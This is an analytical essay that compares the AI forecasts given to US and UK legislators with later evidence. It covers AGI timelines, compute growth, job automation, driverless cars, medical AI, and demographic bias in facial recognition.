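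The example concerned ChatGPT in January 2023, so later progress can't make it false. A newer model wouldn't show much by solving the puzzle, because Parliament published the puzzle and its solution that same day, and developers train models on public web pages. A problem whose solution nobody has written down is a better test of the weakness Osborne described, and AI systems passed that test with the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. Those proofs don't show that the same systems never miss something obvious to a child.

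Osborne's forecast was cautious. He saw every reason to expect that AI might match people this century, but didn't think it was imminent, and he called predicting the future "a mug's game". Cohen, on the same panel, said he had no idea when superhuman AI would come. He concluded that governments should prepare for an early arrival, because they would be "out of luck" if it came and they hadn't prepared.

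### July 2023: one revised estimate and one formula

On 25 July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he now thought human-level AI would take between a few years and a couple of decades, having once expected it to take between a few decades and a century. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

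He had been persuaded by abilities that he and many other experts hadn't expected. He wrote that the method behind ChatGPT, though not revolutionary, had produced them with enough data and computing power. He still thought these systems lacked something to do with reasoning. Based on his own research, he thought a breakthrough on this could be close, and he was right. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, 14 months later.

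In testimony to senators at the same hearing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips that trained it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years (equivalent to multiplying by about 1.4 to 2 each year), and the algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

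| Growth per year | Slowest case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 5 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.4 | 2 |
| Chips and speed together | 2.8 | 10 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2 | 2 |
| Everything together | 5.7 | 20 |

Later estimates support the hardware part. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put the growth of training compute at fivefold a year, near the middle of Amodei's range of 2.8 to 10. The top of his range matches an older trend. Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, recalled in a statement published by Senator Schumer's office that the compute of the largest models was growing tenfold a year when researchers plotted it. Brockman's doubling time equals growth of about elevenfold a year, so growth seems to have slowed by half since then.

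Multiplying Epoch's estimate of fivefold growth a year by Amodei's estimate of twofold for algorithms gives tenfold a year, well within Amodei's range of roughly 6- to 20-fold for the total. The figure for algorithms is the least certain, and Kaplan noted that this kind of progress is harder to measure. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the total would be 30-fold and Amodei's range would have been too low.

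Amodei's range also widens quickly. He asked senators to make policy for the technology of two or three years ahead, and over three years his slowest case gives about 180-fold growth and his fastest 8,000-fold. Even an exact figure wouldn't show what a model could do, because the formula measures the input, and ten times the input doesn't make a model ten times as capable. Kaplan's account of scaling laws fills part of this gap. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. But a smooth curve of test scores doesn't show at what point a model can do a scientist's job.

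Amodei projected from this trend that within two to three years AI might help people reach extraordinary insights across much of science and engineering. His forecast about biological weapons rested on the same projection. The period ended in July 2026. The words "may" and "extraordinary" make the claim too vague to check, but he was right about the direction. By September AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, and that autumn's mathematical proofs were extraordinary, but mathematics and software are only two of the many fields he had in mind.

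### September 2023: a sceptic inside the industry

LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, drew a different conclusion from the same progress. On 19 September 2023 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that AI researchers had repeatedly found a new idea, expected it to lead to human-level intelligence and been disappointed. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that language models couldn't reason or plan, and could only retrieve plans from their training and adapt them. The systems that could plan, he said, did so only in games such as poker and Go. He thought AI would probably learn to plan in the real world over the next decade, using designs very different from models that produce one word at a time.

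By 2026, AI agents could plan and carry out long tasks on real computer networks. Developers had built them on language models, which LeCun had not expected. He could reply that these agents still only recombine plans they have seen, that his examples of what AI lacked included robots that clear the dinner table, and that the decade in his forecast runs until 2033.

LeCun pictured human-level AI arriving "a decade or two from now" and added that the number might be wrong. Two months earlier, Bengio had told senators that LeCun shared his estimate of a few years to a couple of decades. LeCun's own words fit only the later part of that range, so a witness's own testimony is a safer source for their forecast than another witness's account of it.

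### Three years, and a coin toss for 2028

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told senators that somebody could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. TechTarget reported that he cited the model o1 as evidence of rapid progress and acknowledged that significant gaps remained.

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said it was plausible that AGI would be built within three years, using OpenAI's definition of the term. TechTarget told its readers that AGI meant almost human-level cognition, which is easier to reach, so anyone who checked the forecast from its article alone would be checking a different claim. The three years end in September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Even if AGI has not been built by then, that would not prove Saunders wrong, because he said only that it was plausible.

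Kokotajlo based his 50% forecast for the end of 2028 on what the companies were already doing. They planned to reach superintelligence by automating their own research, AI had taken over nearly all the coding, and they had begun training it to do the rest of the research. If they succeeded, he said, people would go from managing AI workers to resembling the board of a company staffed entirely by AI.

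Going from automating coding to automating all of AI R&D may be a bigger step than it sounds. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it almost instantly, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work only doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last and probably hardest parts, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a 2026 report from the think tank IFP, says that evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that how much this would accelerate AI is much less well understood.

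A shortage of chips could also slow the trend. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while that of frontier training runs grows fivefold. A developer whose largest run grows at that rate needs to double its share of the supply every year, so one that started with 3% would need 96% after five years. Epoch AI also notes that the top laboratories can keep growing for now by taking a larger share of the world's computing power, but that within a few years their growth may depend on how many chips the world makes. This limit might come too late to affect a forecast for 2028, but it is a serious problem for a forecast that extends the same curve to 2035.

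It is too early to say whether Kokotajlo is right. He also asked the government to make companies spend less of their computing power on automating research, perhaps 10% instead of the roughly half that OpenAI and Anthropic spend now. If the government does this before 2029, nobody will know whether his forecast was sound.

### How the definition changes the verdicts

The table applies each definition of AGI to the forecasts of human-level AI. The last column is based on the assumption that by November 2026 the best models could match people on most cognitive tasks that someone can set and grade. Many researchers would dispute this assumption, but it shows how much the results depend on the definition.

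| Forecast | If AGI must do most economically valuable work | If success on most set tasks is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Jennings, May 2016: extremely long way away | Too vague to check | Too vague to check |
| Brockman, November 2016: 10 to 100 years | Near end held up; far end too early to say | Failed, by a few weeks or months |
| Etzioni, February 2018: 20 to 25 years or more | Too early to say | Failed |
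| Persons, June 2018: decades, if ever | Too early to say | Failed |
| Brockman, June 2018: can't rule it out | Too vague to check | Too vague to check |
| Osborne, January 2023: possibly this century | Too early to say | Held up |
| Bengio, July 2023: a few years to two decades | Too early to say | Held up |
| LeCun, September 2023: a decade or two | Too early to say | Failed |
| Saunders, September 2024: plausible in three years | Too early to say | Held up |

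Almost every forecast is still open under the strict definition, while the only forecasts that fail under the loose one came from people who expected to wait at least ten years. The witnesses didn't share a definition, so it would be unfair to judge them all by one column. Saunders adopted the strict definition, so he can't claim success yet. Bengio's own definition is close to the loose one, so his forecast has the best claim to have held up already. Etzioni spoke of "true human-level intelligence" and had dismissed a test that machines could pass by fooling people, so he could reasonably reject the last column.

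### Did extrapolation work better?

The people who extrapolated trends predicted the direction of the field better than the sceptics did. Brockman expected general systems to replace narrow ones, and Amodei expected rapid gains in science and engineering. The sceptics were usually right about what AI couldn't do when they spoke, but Etzioni in particular assumed that those limits would last. LeCun warned senators against extrapolating the limitations of current systems, but his own account of language models became an example of that mistake.

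The results are less one-sided for claims that can be checked exactly. Brockman's forecast of training compute, the most precise extrapolation in the record, was wrong by a factor of about 46. Etzioni, a sceptic who had thought about what the Turing test measured, gave the best answer to Massie's question about the test.

There are also very few cases. If both methods were equally good, extrapolation would win three out of three independent comparisons by luck one time in eight. Its actual record is more mixed than that, and the cases aren't independent. Brockman, Amodei, Saunders and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI, where they would have seen much of the same evidence and heard the same arguments.

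All these forecasts cover a single decade, in which companies multiplied their spending on AI and the results kept improving, so they are closer to one trial than to nine independent ones. LeCun's history of the field suggests that in earlier decades, witnesses who judged by the difficulty of the science would have made more accurate forecasts. The record shows that in 2018 nobody had good enough evidence to tell Congress with confidence that general AI was decades away, but it can't show that the trend will hold for the next ten years.

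## Forecasts about jobs, driverless cars and medicine

Forecasts about jobs, driverless cars and medicine should be easier to check than forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because statisticians count workers, insurers count crashes and hospitals run trials. Checking them is still difficult because witnesses often estimated what machines would be able to do, which can differ greatly from how employers, motorists and doctors choose to use them.

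### A third of British jobs

On 28 June 2016 Angus Knowles-Cutler, a vice chairman of the consulting firm Deloitte, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that machines could take over about 35% of British jobs in the next 10 to 20 years, "purely from a technology point of view" (*Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2016). Deloitte had worked out the figure with the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, and Osborne was on the same panel.

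Knowles-Cutler cautioned that the figure did not account for social and political resistance, the difficulty of installing the technology, or whether a machine would cost less than a worker. He estimated that about 2 million jobs were at risk in retail, 1.5 million in transport, and 1 million in accommodation and food. Jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more.

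Knowles-Cutler said that over the previous 15 years technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs and helped create 3.5 million, which paid £10,000 a year more on average. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked why national productivity had barely grown if technology was doing so much. Knowles-Cutler suggested that labour was cheap enough for many employers not to bother with machines. If he was right, cheap labour would also delay job losses from automation.

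Osborne agreed that new occupations would appear but worried about their pay. A lorry driver replaced by an autonomous vehicle might end up in a service job that paid much less. He also told MPs that algorithms were already doing some of the work of paralegals, junior lawyers, accountants and auditors, but his own analysis showed that jobs were safer the more they paid. MPs got little help in deciding whether the new risk to office work mattered more than the greater risk to low-paid work.

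### How Frey and Osborne got their number

Frey and Osborne had published the original American estimate in 2013, in *The Future of Employment*. They used a US government database that describes the duties of 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand according to whether they could be automated with the best equipment of the day and enough data. They also picked nine traits that they thought would be hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The database scores every occupation on these traits. They fitted a statistical model to the scores and labels of the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Deloitte's 35% for Britain came from the same approach.

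The model extended the opinions of a roomful of experts to jobs they hadn't discussed, and it contained no data on employers replacing workers. Because of the cut-off, an occupation at 71% counts in full while one at 69% doesn't count at all, so the 47% isn't an expected share of jobs lost.

Two stories from the June hearing show why automatable jobs aren't always lost. Osborne recalled the typing pools of the 1950s. Word processors couldn't do everything typists did, such as chat with colleagues or make coffee, but they did enough of the work to end the job. Knowles-Cutler described research that took him a 12-hour day as a graduate analyst in 1985 and that a young colleague had recently repeated in 40 minutes, yet his industry had grown since 1985. When a task becomes 18 times as fast, employers need fewer people for it unless customers want far more of the result. Deloitte's customers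 evidently did, but demand for typing didn't grow enough to save the typists' jobs.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 35% of workers are in automatable occupations, and that employers install machines in half of those occupations and then cut a third of the jobs in them. The loss would be 0.35 × ½ × ⅓, or about 6% of all jobs, not counting any new jobs created.

Later estimates were lower. At a hearing published as *Automation and the future of work* (2019), Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress told the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had found that 14% of jobs might become obsolete and about 30% might change significantly. The OECD's researchers had used a survey of individual workers' daily tasks, which often differ considerably between people with the same job title.

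### Washington asks for retraining and better statistics

American witnesses gave fewer numbers. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, told senators in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) that there was "an urgent need for training and re-training". He expected demand for people with technical skills to grow and cited an estimate that jobs for computer and information analysts would increase by almost 20% by 2024. At the same hearing, Moore (2016) said that workers wouldn't need a computer science degree but would have to be able to work with advanced machines. In an endnote, he cited a forecast by the research firm Forrester that AI would eliminate 6% of jobs in five years.

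In June 2018 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was also working at Google, asked the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee to think about tasks rather than whole jobs. She had just spent days in an intensive care unit with her mother, where she saw that a nurse does hundreds of different tasks in a shift. She argued that nobody was going to automate nursing, but that a voice assistant might take over some of the typing of patient notes. Tony Dundon, a professor of work and employment, and Nick Jennings, by then at Imperial College London, told MPs much the same in 2019.

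Tim Persons of the Government Accountability Office thought call-centre and retail workers might be vulnerable in the near term, but said of the overall effect that "nobody really knows". He passed on his experts' advice that the Bureau of Labor Statistics should collect more or different data, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also wanted measurement to come first. This testimony has aged better than most of what legislators heard about jobs in these years. The most detailed American study of AI and employment later used records from a private payroll company.

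### "Six, seven years on"

In 2016 the MP Stephen Metcalfe started a parliamentary group on AI, partly because he worried that AI would replace his constituents. At a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing in January 2023, published as *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that "six, seven years on, we have not really seen any impact". He asked for specific examples of AI replacing people instead of helping them.

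Michael Cohen, the Oxford doctoral researcher, could only compare AI to the combustion engine, which replaced horses. Metcalfe replied that people are more flexible than horses. Cohen agreed that this flexibility was why nothing had happened yet, since AI couldn't do what people do. But he didn't expect "gradual encroachment". His analogy implied that AI would have little effect for a long time and then a large one.

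Osborne, on the same panel, now said AI was better thought of as a collaborator. His one example of replacement was fashion models, a job that he and Frey had given a 98% probability of being automatable in 2013. People had laughed at that estimate, but he said companies were now charging fashion brands for digital models. He gave no figure for human models out of work, so the example supports the claim that the job can be automated but doesn't show whether anyone lost it.

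Metcalfe's observation was reasonable, and it is strong evidence against Forrester's 6% figure. But he was describing the effects of narrow AI, and ChatGPT was still new.

### What the employment data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of harm. It uses monthly records, up to September 2025, from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate allows for shocks to individual firms, so a company that cut back on everyone wouldn't produce the effect. The fall was concentrated where AI automates tasks rather than assists people, and employers employed fewer people but didn't cut pay. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs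 Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported an August 2026 update with the same conclusion.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to look for signs that AI was hurting recent graduates' employment. They chose June to August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and because 2026 might be the first year in which AI use was wide enough to have an effect. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees to control for a general slowdown. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

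Both studies could be right. Suppose 30% of young graduates work in exposed occupations and employment there falls by 16%, displacing about 5% of the group. If three quarters of those displaced find other work, unemployment rises by little more than one percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss. Graduates who became baristas would count as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but as missing in the payroll data.

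The other possibility is that something besides AI caused much of the 16%. Employers hired many young programmers during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they excluded technology firms, which weakens that explanation. However, controlling for shocks to each firm can't remove the effect of a shock that hit junior staff in particular occupations across many firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that excluding occupations people can do remotely made little difference, but Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that remote work was associated with higher graduate unemployment in 2026.

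Workers report little displacement. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon and carried out that July and August. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 3% would be about one percentage point. Three per cent of American workers is still about 5 million people. But the survey relies on workers knowing why they lost a job, and people who were never hired have no job loss to report.

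AI has probably reduced entry-level employment noticeably in some occupations, but total employment very little. In *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, Wilkins (2026) came to a similar view in November, that AI was finally having an effect, though a smaller one than might be expected.

This conflicts with what several witnesses predicted. In 2019 Ian Brinkley of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development told MPs he would be "less worried about young people" than about older workers with few skills. So far, young people have fared worse. One plausible reason is that junior workers do more of the tasks for which written instructions already exist.

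The other surprise was in software jobs. Stephen Muggleton, a machine learning professor at Imperial College, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2016) that employers were approaching his students before they had finished their degrees. Frey and Osborne had given software application developers about a 4% chance of being automatable. By 2025, software engineering was a standard example of a profession highly exposed to AI.

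### Driverless cars

At the same session, on 24 May 2016, Philip Nelson, who chaired the UK's research councils, said that trials of driverless cars in California had shown lower accident rates than ordinary driving. Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, wanted more than proof that a mediocre driver is better than a bad one. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, answered that the real test would be falling insurance costs for autonomous vehicles. He said people would eventually be unable to get insurance to drive their own cars.

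Nelson's claim went well beyond the evidence. Google's cars, the most experienced in California, had driven themselves about 1.5 million miles by then, with people on board ready to take over. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which drops to 5% when *rm* reaches 3. A fleet would therefore need to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million), or about 250 million miles, without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it had a lower death rate than human drivers.

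Buckingham's test was better because insurance claims are far more common than deaths. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, published a comparison covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims, against 78 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and two injury claims, against 26 expected. Waymo staff helped write the study, and the cars drove in a few well-mapped, mostly sunny cities, but it is hard to attribute gaps of 88% and 92% to those factors alone. Nelson turned out to be right about injuries, although he didn't have this evidence in 2016.

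Driverless cars arrived slowly. By the summer of 2025 Waymo was selling rides without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, while the British government was still planning its first small commercial pilots for spring 2026. Osborne told MPs in June 2016 that many driving occupations, including inter-city trucking, would "imminently be under threat", but the American company Aurora began regular driverless truck runs in Texas only in 2025. Osborne was more accurate about taxis, expecting that even in 10 to 15 years the technology wouldn't do everything a London cabbie does.

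Moore told senators that autonomous vehicles combined with public transport "will unlock urban congestion, transform land use". He gave no date, and the driverless taxi fleets in a few cities are too small to test his forecast. There is reason to doubt it, because a driverless taxi takes up as much road as any other taxi and has to drive empty between passengers.

The most useful transport forecast was about ordinary cars. Horvitz cited research suggesting that warning and automatic braking systems could cut serious injuries from rear-end crashes by nearly 50%. In 2022 a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator reported that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front. The two figures are close, although the partnership measured crashes rather than serious injuries. Total US road deaths nevertheless rose from about 38,000 in 2016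 to about 39,000 in 2024. Rear-end crashes account for a small share of deaths, and many older cars lack automatic braking.

### Medicine

Witnesses made more cautious forecasts about doctors than about drivers. Jennings told MPs in May 2016 that medical knowledge was doubering every 18 months to two years by some measures, so doctors needed software that could suggest possibilities they hadn't considered. He expected doctors and software to work together. Horvitz called AI "a sleeping giant for healthcare". He wanted hospitals to use it to catch staff errors and to predict which patients would soon return, noting that about 20% of Medicare patients did so within 30 days. He thought such systems could save tens of thousands of patients a year.

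In January 2023 Osborne told MPs that Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that all radiologists would be out of a job within six years, and that this hadn't happened. Hinton had actually said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Osborne turned a forecast about skill into one about employment, the same confusion that had repeatedly affected his own estimate.

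In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women who came for breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, software sorted the scans by risk, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the group with software sorting, with 44% fewer readings. Almost half of a core task disappeared, but radiologists still made the decisions, much as Li's distinction between tasks and jobs would suggest.

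Osborne had also advised against using AI for diagnosis "immediately", preferring to automate NHS staff's paperwork. The trial suggests he was too cautious about screening. Paperwork did become a major use of AI, in the form Li had imagined, though she had talked about nurses and doctors were prominent early users. Tierney and colleagues (2025) studied a large Californian medical group's use of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The software saved nearly 16,000 hours over 2.5 million visits, or just over 20 seconds a visit, so the greater benefit may be that doctors can look at the patient.

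Horvitz's safety nets have a poorer record. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used American system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had missed two thirds of the cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, and nurses and doctors soon learn to ignore an alarm that unreliable.

### Timing, direction and kind of work

| Forecast | Verdict | Main error, if any |
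|---|---|---|
| Knowles-Cutler, 2016: machines could do 35% of UK jobs in 10 to 20 years | Too early to say | None yet |
| Osborne, 2016: office work now at risk | Held up | None |
| Osborne, 2016: driving jobs imminently under threat | Failed | Timing |
| Forrester, cited by Moore, 2016: 6% of jobs gone in five years | Failed | Timing |
| Nelson, 2016: driverless cars are safer | Held up for injuries; too early to say for deaths | None, but weak evidence |
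| Buckingham, 2016: insurers will stop covering human drivers | Too vague to check | No date |
| Moore, 2016: less congestion, new land use | Too vague to check | No date |
| Horvitz, 2016: braking systems could nearly halve rear-end injuries | Held up | None |
| Jennings, 2016: AI as the doctor's partner | Held up | None |
| Persons, 2018: call-centre and retail jobs vulnerable in the near term | Too vague to check | No size or date |
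| Brinkley, 2019: older workers a bigger worry than young ones | Failed so far | Kind of work |

When witnesses got the timing wrong, they always expected change too soon. Their clearest error about the direction of change was in their advice on training. Horvitz and others assumed that computing skills would protect workers from automation, but those skills may have left people starting careers in software more exposed to it. Experienced programmers have done better, so the advice wasn't entirely wrong.

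The errors about which kinds of work machines would take over first have a common source. In 2016 witnesses expected machines to replace lorry drivers well before programmers, partly because driving pays less and seems to need less education. But a company can distribute a code-writing program to a million customers in a day, and mistakes in a draft usually do little harm. A driverless lorry needs sensors, maintenance and permission to use the road, and its mistakes can kill people.

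## Warnings about biased systems and facial recognition

In November 2016 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft warned senators that AI systems could pick up bias from their training data. Horvitz wrote that people may collect the data in a skewed way or use the system on a population unlike the one that supplied it. His example was software that helps judges decide whom to release on bail. The Register reported that he told the hearing nobody wants "high-stakes applications to have cultural biases".

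Horvitz's warning held up, including in healthcare, where he had been especially hopeful about AI. He named no date or product, but examples soon appeared. Amazon trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of its recruitment records, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those selected from 18% to 47%.

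### The Gender Shades test

Joy Buolamwini, a doctoral student at MIT who had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, presented Congress with measurements of bias. She and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research had tested how software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. Because existing collections of test photos consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, *Gender Shades* (2018) used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

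| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the overall error rates, which ran from 6% to 12%, would not have known about these gaps. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the researchers also looked at the South African portraits alone, where photo quality was consistent. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in that group, but it misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women.

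Buolamwini took these results to the House Oversight Committee in May 2019. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) mistakenly gives the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men as 0.08%, when the study found 0.8%, which exaggerates the gap. She asked Congress to halt police use of facial recognition until it had passed rules. She also wanted companies to get people's consent, test their products for bias and let outsiders check them, and she wanted legal protection for researchers who did the checking.

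A month later she gave the House Science Committee a broader statement, also titled *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). It covered the burden on people a system fails to recognise, such as a transgender Uber driver who faced more than 100 identity checks in 18 months.

### How a rare error produces many wrong names

Facial recognition software compares two photos and scores their similarity. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Charles Romine, who ran the information technology laboratory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained both errors to another House committee in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2020). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false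 negatives.

The harm from each type of error depends on the task. When a phone checks its owner's face, a false negative means the owner has to try again. When police search a database for a suspect, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020), Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, which represents makers of the technology, cited an algorithm that wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, 0.025% of pairs of Black men and 0.01% of pairs of white men. Parker stressed how low these rates are, and they are low for a single comparison.

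But a search makes one comparison for every photo in the database. The expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*, where *N* is the number of photos and *f* is the false-match rate. If police search for a white man among a million photos of other white men, they should expect 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 false matches. An equivalent search for a Black woman would produce 1,000. Even if the software finds her, her name will be one of about 1,001. People therefore need to know the size of a search before they can take comfort in a low false-match rate. Police can reduce false matches by using a much stricter threshold, and some search algorithms keep false positives steady as the database grows.

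The same arithmetic explains the 91% false-positive rate that Buolamwini's May testimony gave for South Wales Police. That was the share of *alerts* that were wrong. The software flagged only a small fraction of the faces it scanned, but almost nobody who walks past a police camera is on a watchlist, so most of its matches were wrong.

### NIST tests the algorithms

In December 2019 NIST published a far larger test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were police mugshots, visa and immigration portraits, and border-crossing pictures.

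False positives often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With most algorithms they were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, although NIST didn't test causes. In American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False negatives differed much less, usually by a factor below three, and in mugshots they were lowest for Black people. A few of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives.

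Romine presented the results to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform on 15 January 2020, and other witnesses drew opposite conclusions from them. The hearing transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), records Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute saying that some systems were "100 times less accurate" for Black and Asian people. A hundredfold rise in false matches, say from 0.01% to 1%, is serious, but it lowers the share of correct rejections only from 99.99% to 99%. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, correctly answered that the best algorithms showed "little to no bias", but no law required police to buy those algorithms.

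Mark Meadows, a Republican member of the committee, made the boldest forecast that day, predicting that false positives "will be eliminated within months", but they weren't. Six months earlier, Romine had told Congress it was "unlikely" that systems would ever be equally accurate for every group (Nextgov, *Experts Tell Congress Facial Recognition’s Bias Problem May Be Here to Stay*, 2019), and so far he has been right.

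### The industry's objections

Parker's main complaint about *Gender Shades* was that it hadn't tested facial recognition. Guessing a stranger's sex from a photo and deciding whether two photos show the same person are different tasks that need different software. NIST agreed, and criticised people who cited the study as evidence about facial recognition.

Buolamwini and Gebru had not made that claim. They described their work as a study of gender classification and said identification still needed testing. In her testimony, Buolamwini also cited separate research on recognition, including a government-backed study in which 11 commercial systems were slower and less accurate on darker skin. NIST's own test then found large disparities in recognition. The objection was a good reason not to quote the 35% figure in a debate about police searches, but it didn't show that those searches were fair.

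*Gender Shades* also had a measurable effect on the products it tested. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of 31%.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, while Amazon advised police to require 99%. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting. Amazon was right that a stricter setting would have produced fewer errors, but nothing required police to change the default. The test also shows that even a very low error rate can produce false matches when a search makes many comparisons.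 Comparing 535 members with 25,000 photos makes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches amount to about one in 480,000.

Parker also argued that people check the results. He pointed out that police investigators usually ask for a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores, and quoted NIST's remark that differences in false positives are then "immaterial". He left out NIST's next points, that everything then depends on the human reviewer and that there was evidence of poor and uneven human performance.

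### Wrongful arrests

In February 2020 Parker wrote that American police had used facial recognition for more than a decade "without any example" of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. At least three such arrests had already happened. Police in New Jersey had arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019, and he spent ten days in jail. Detroit police had arrested Michael Oliver that July and Robert Williams on 9 January 2020, six days before Parker testified to the House.

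Parker couldn't have known about these cases, because the press didn't report them until later in 2020. But police didn't have to disclose when a search had led to an arrest, so the lack of known cases was weak evidence that there were none. Buolamwini had pointed out in May 2019 that American police departments didn't publish how well their systems performed. Her own example of an arrest was less reliable, because it came from a teenager's lawsuit against Apple, which denied using facial recognition in its shops.

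The Williams case shows how human checking can fail. The software returned his old driving licence photo as a possible match for a shoplifter. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only watched the video of the theft. She picked him, and police held him for 30 hours. A search that finds lookalikes will tend to produce a line-up in which the wrong man looks right, so her choice was not independent confirmation of the match. In June 2020 Detroit's police chief estimated that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

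By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. The true number is probably higher, since a defendant may never learn that police ran a search. But eight is small compared with the number of searches, and better detective work would have prevented most of these arrests.

### Was the warning about accuracy right?

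The software has improved. In 2018 the best algorithms in NIST's tests failed in about 0.25% of mugshot searches. By 2022, according to the Security Industry Association's analysis of NIST data, the top 20 algorithms recognised between 99.7% and 99.8% of people in each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. But those figures cover false negatives, and wrongful arrests come from false positives. The US National Academies reported in 2024 that even the best Western algorithms still had higher false-match rates for some groups, though the rates were low in absolute terms.

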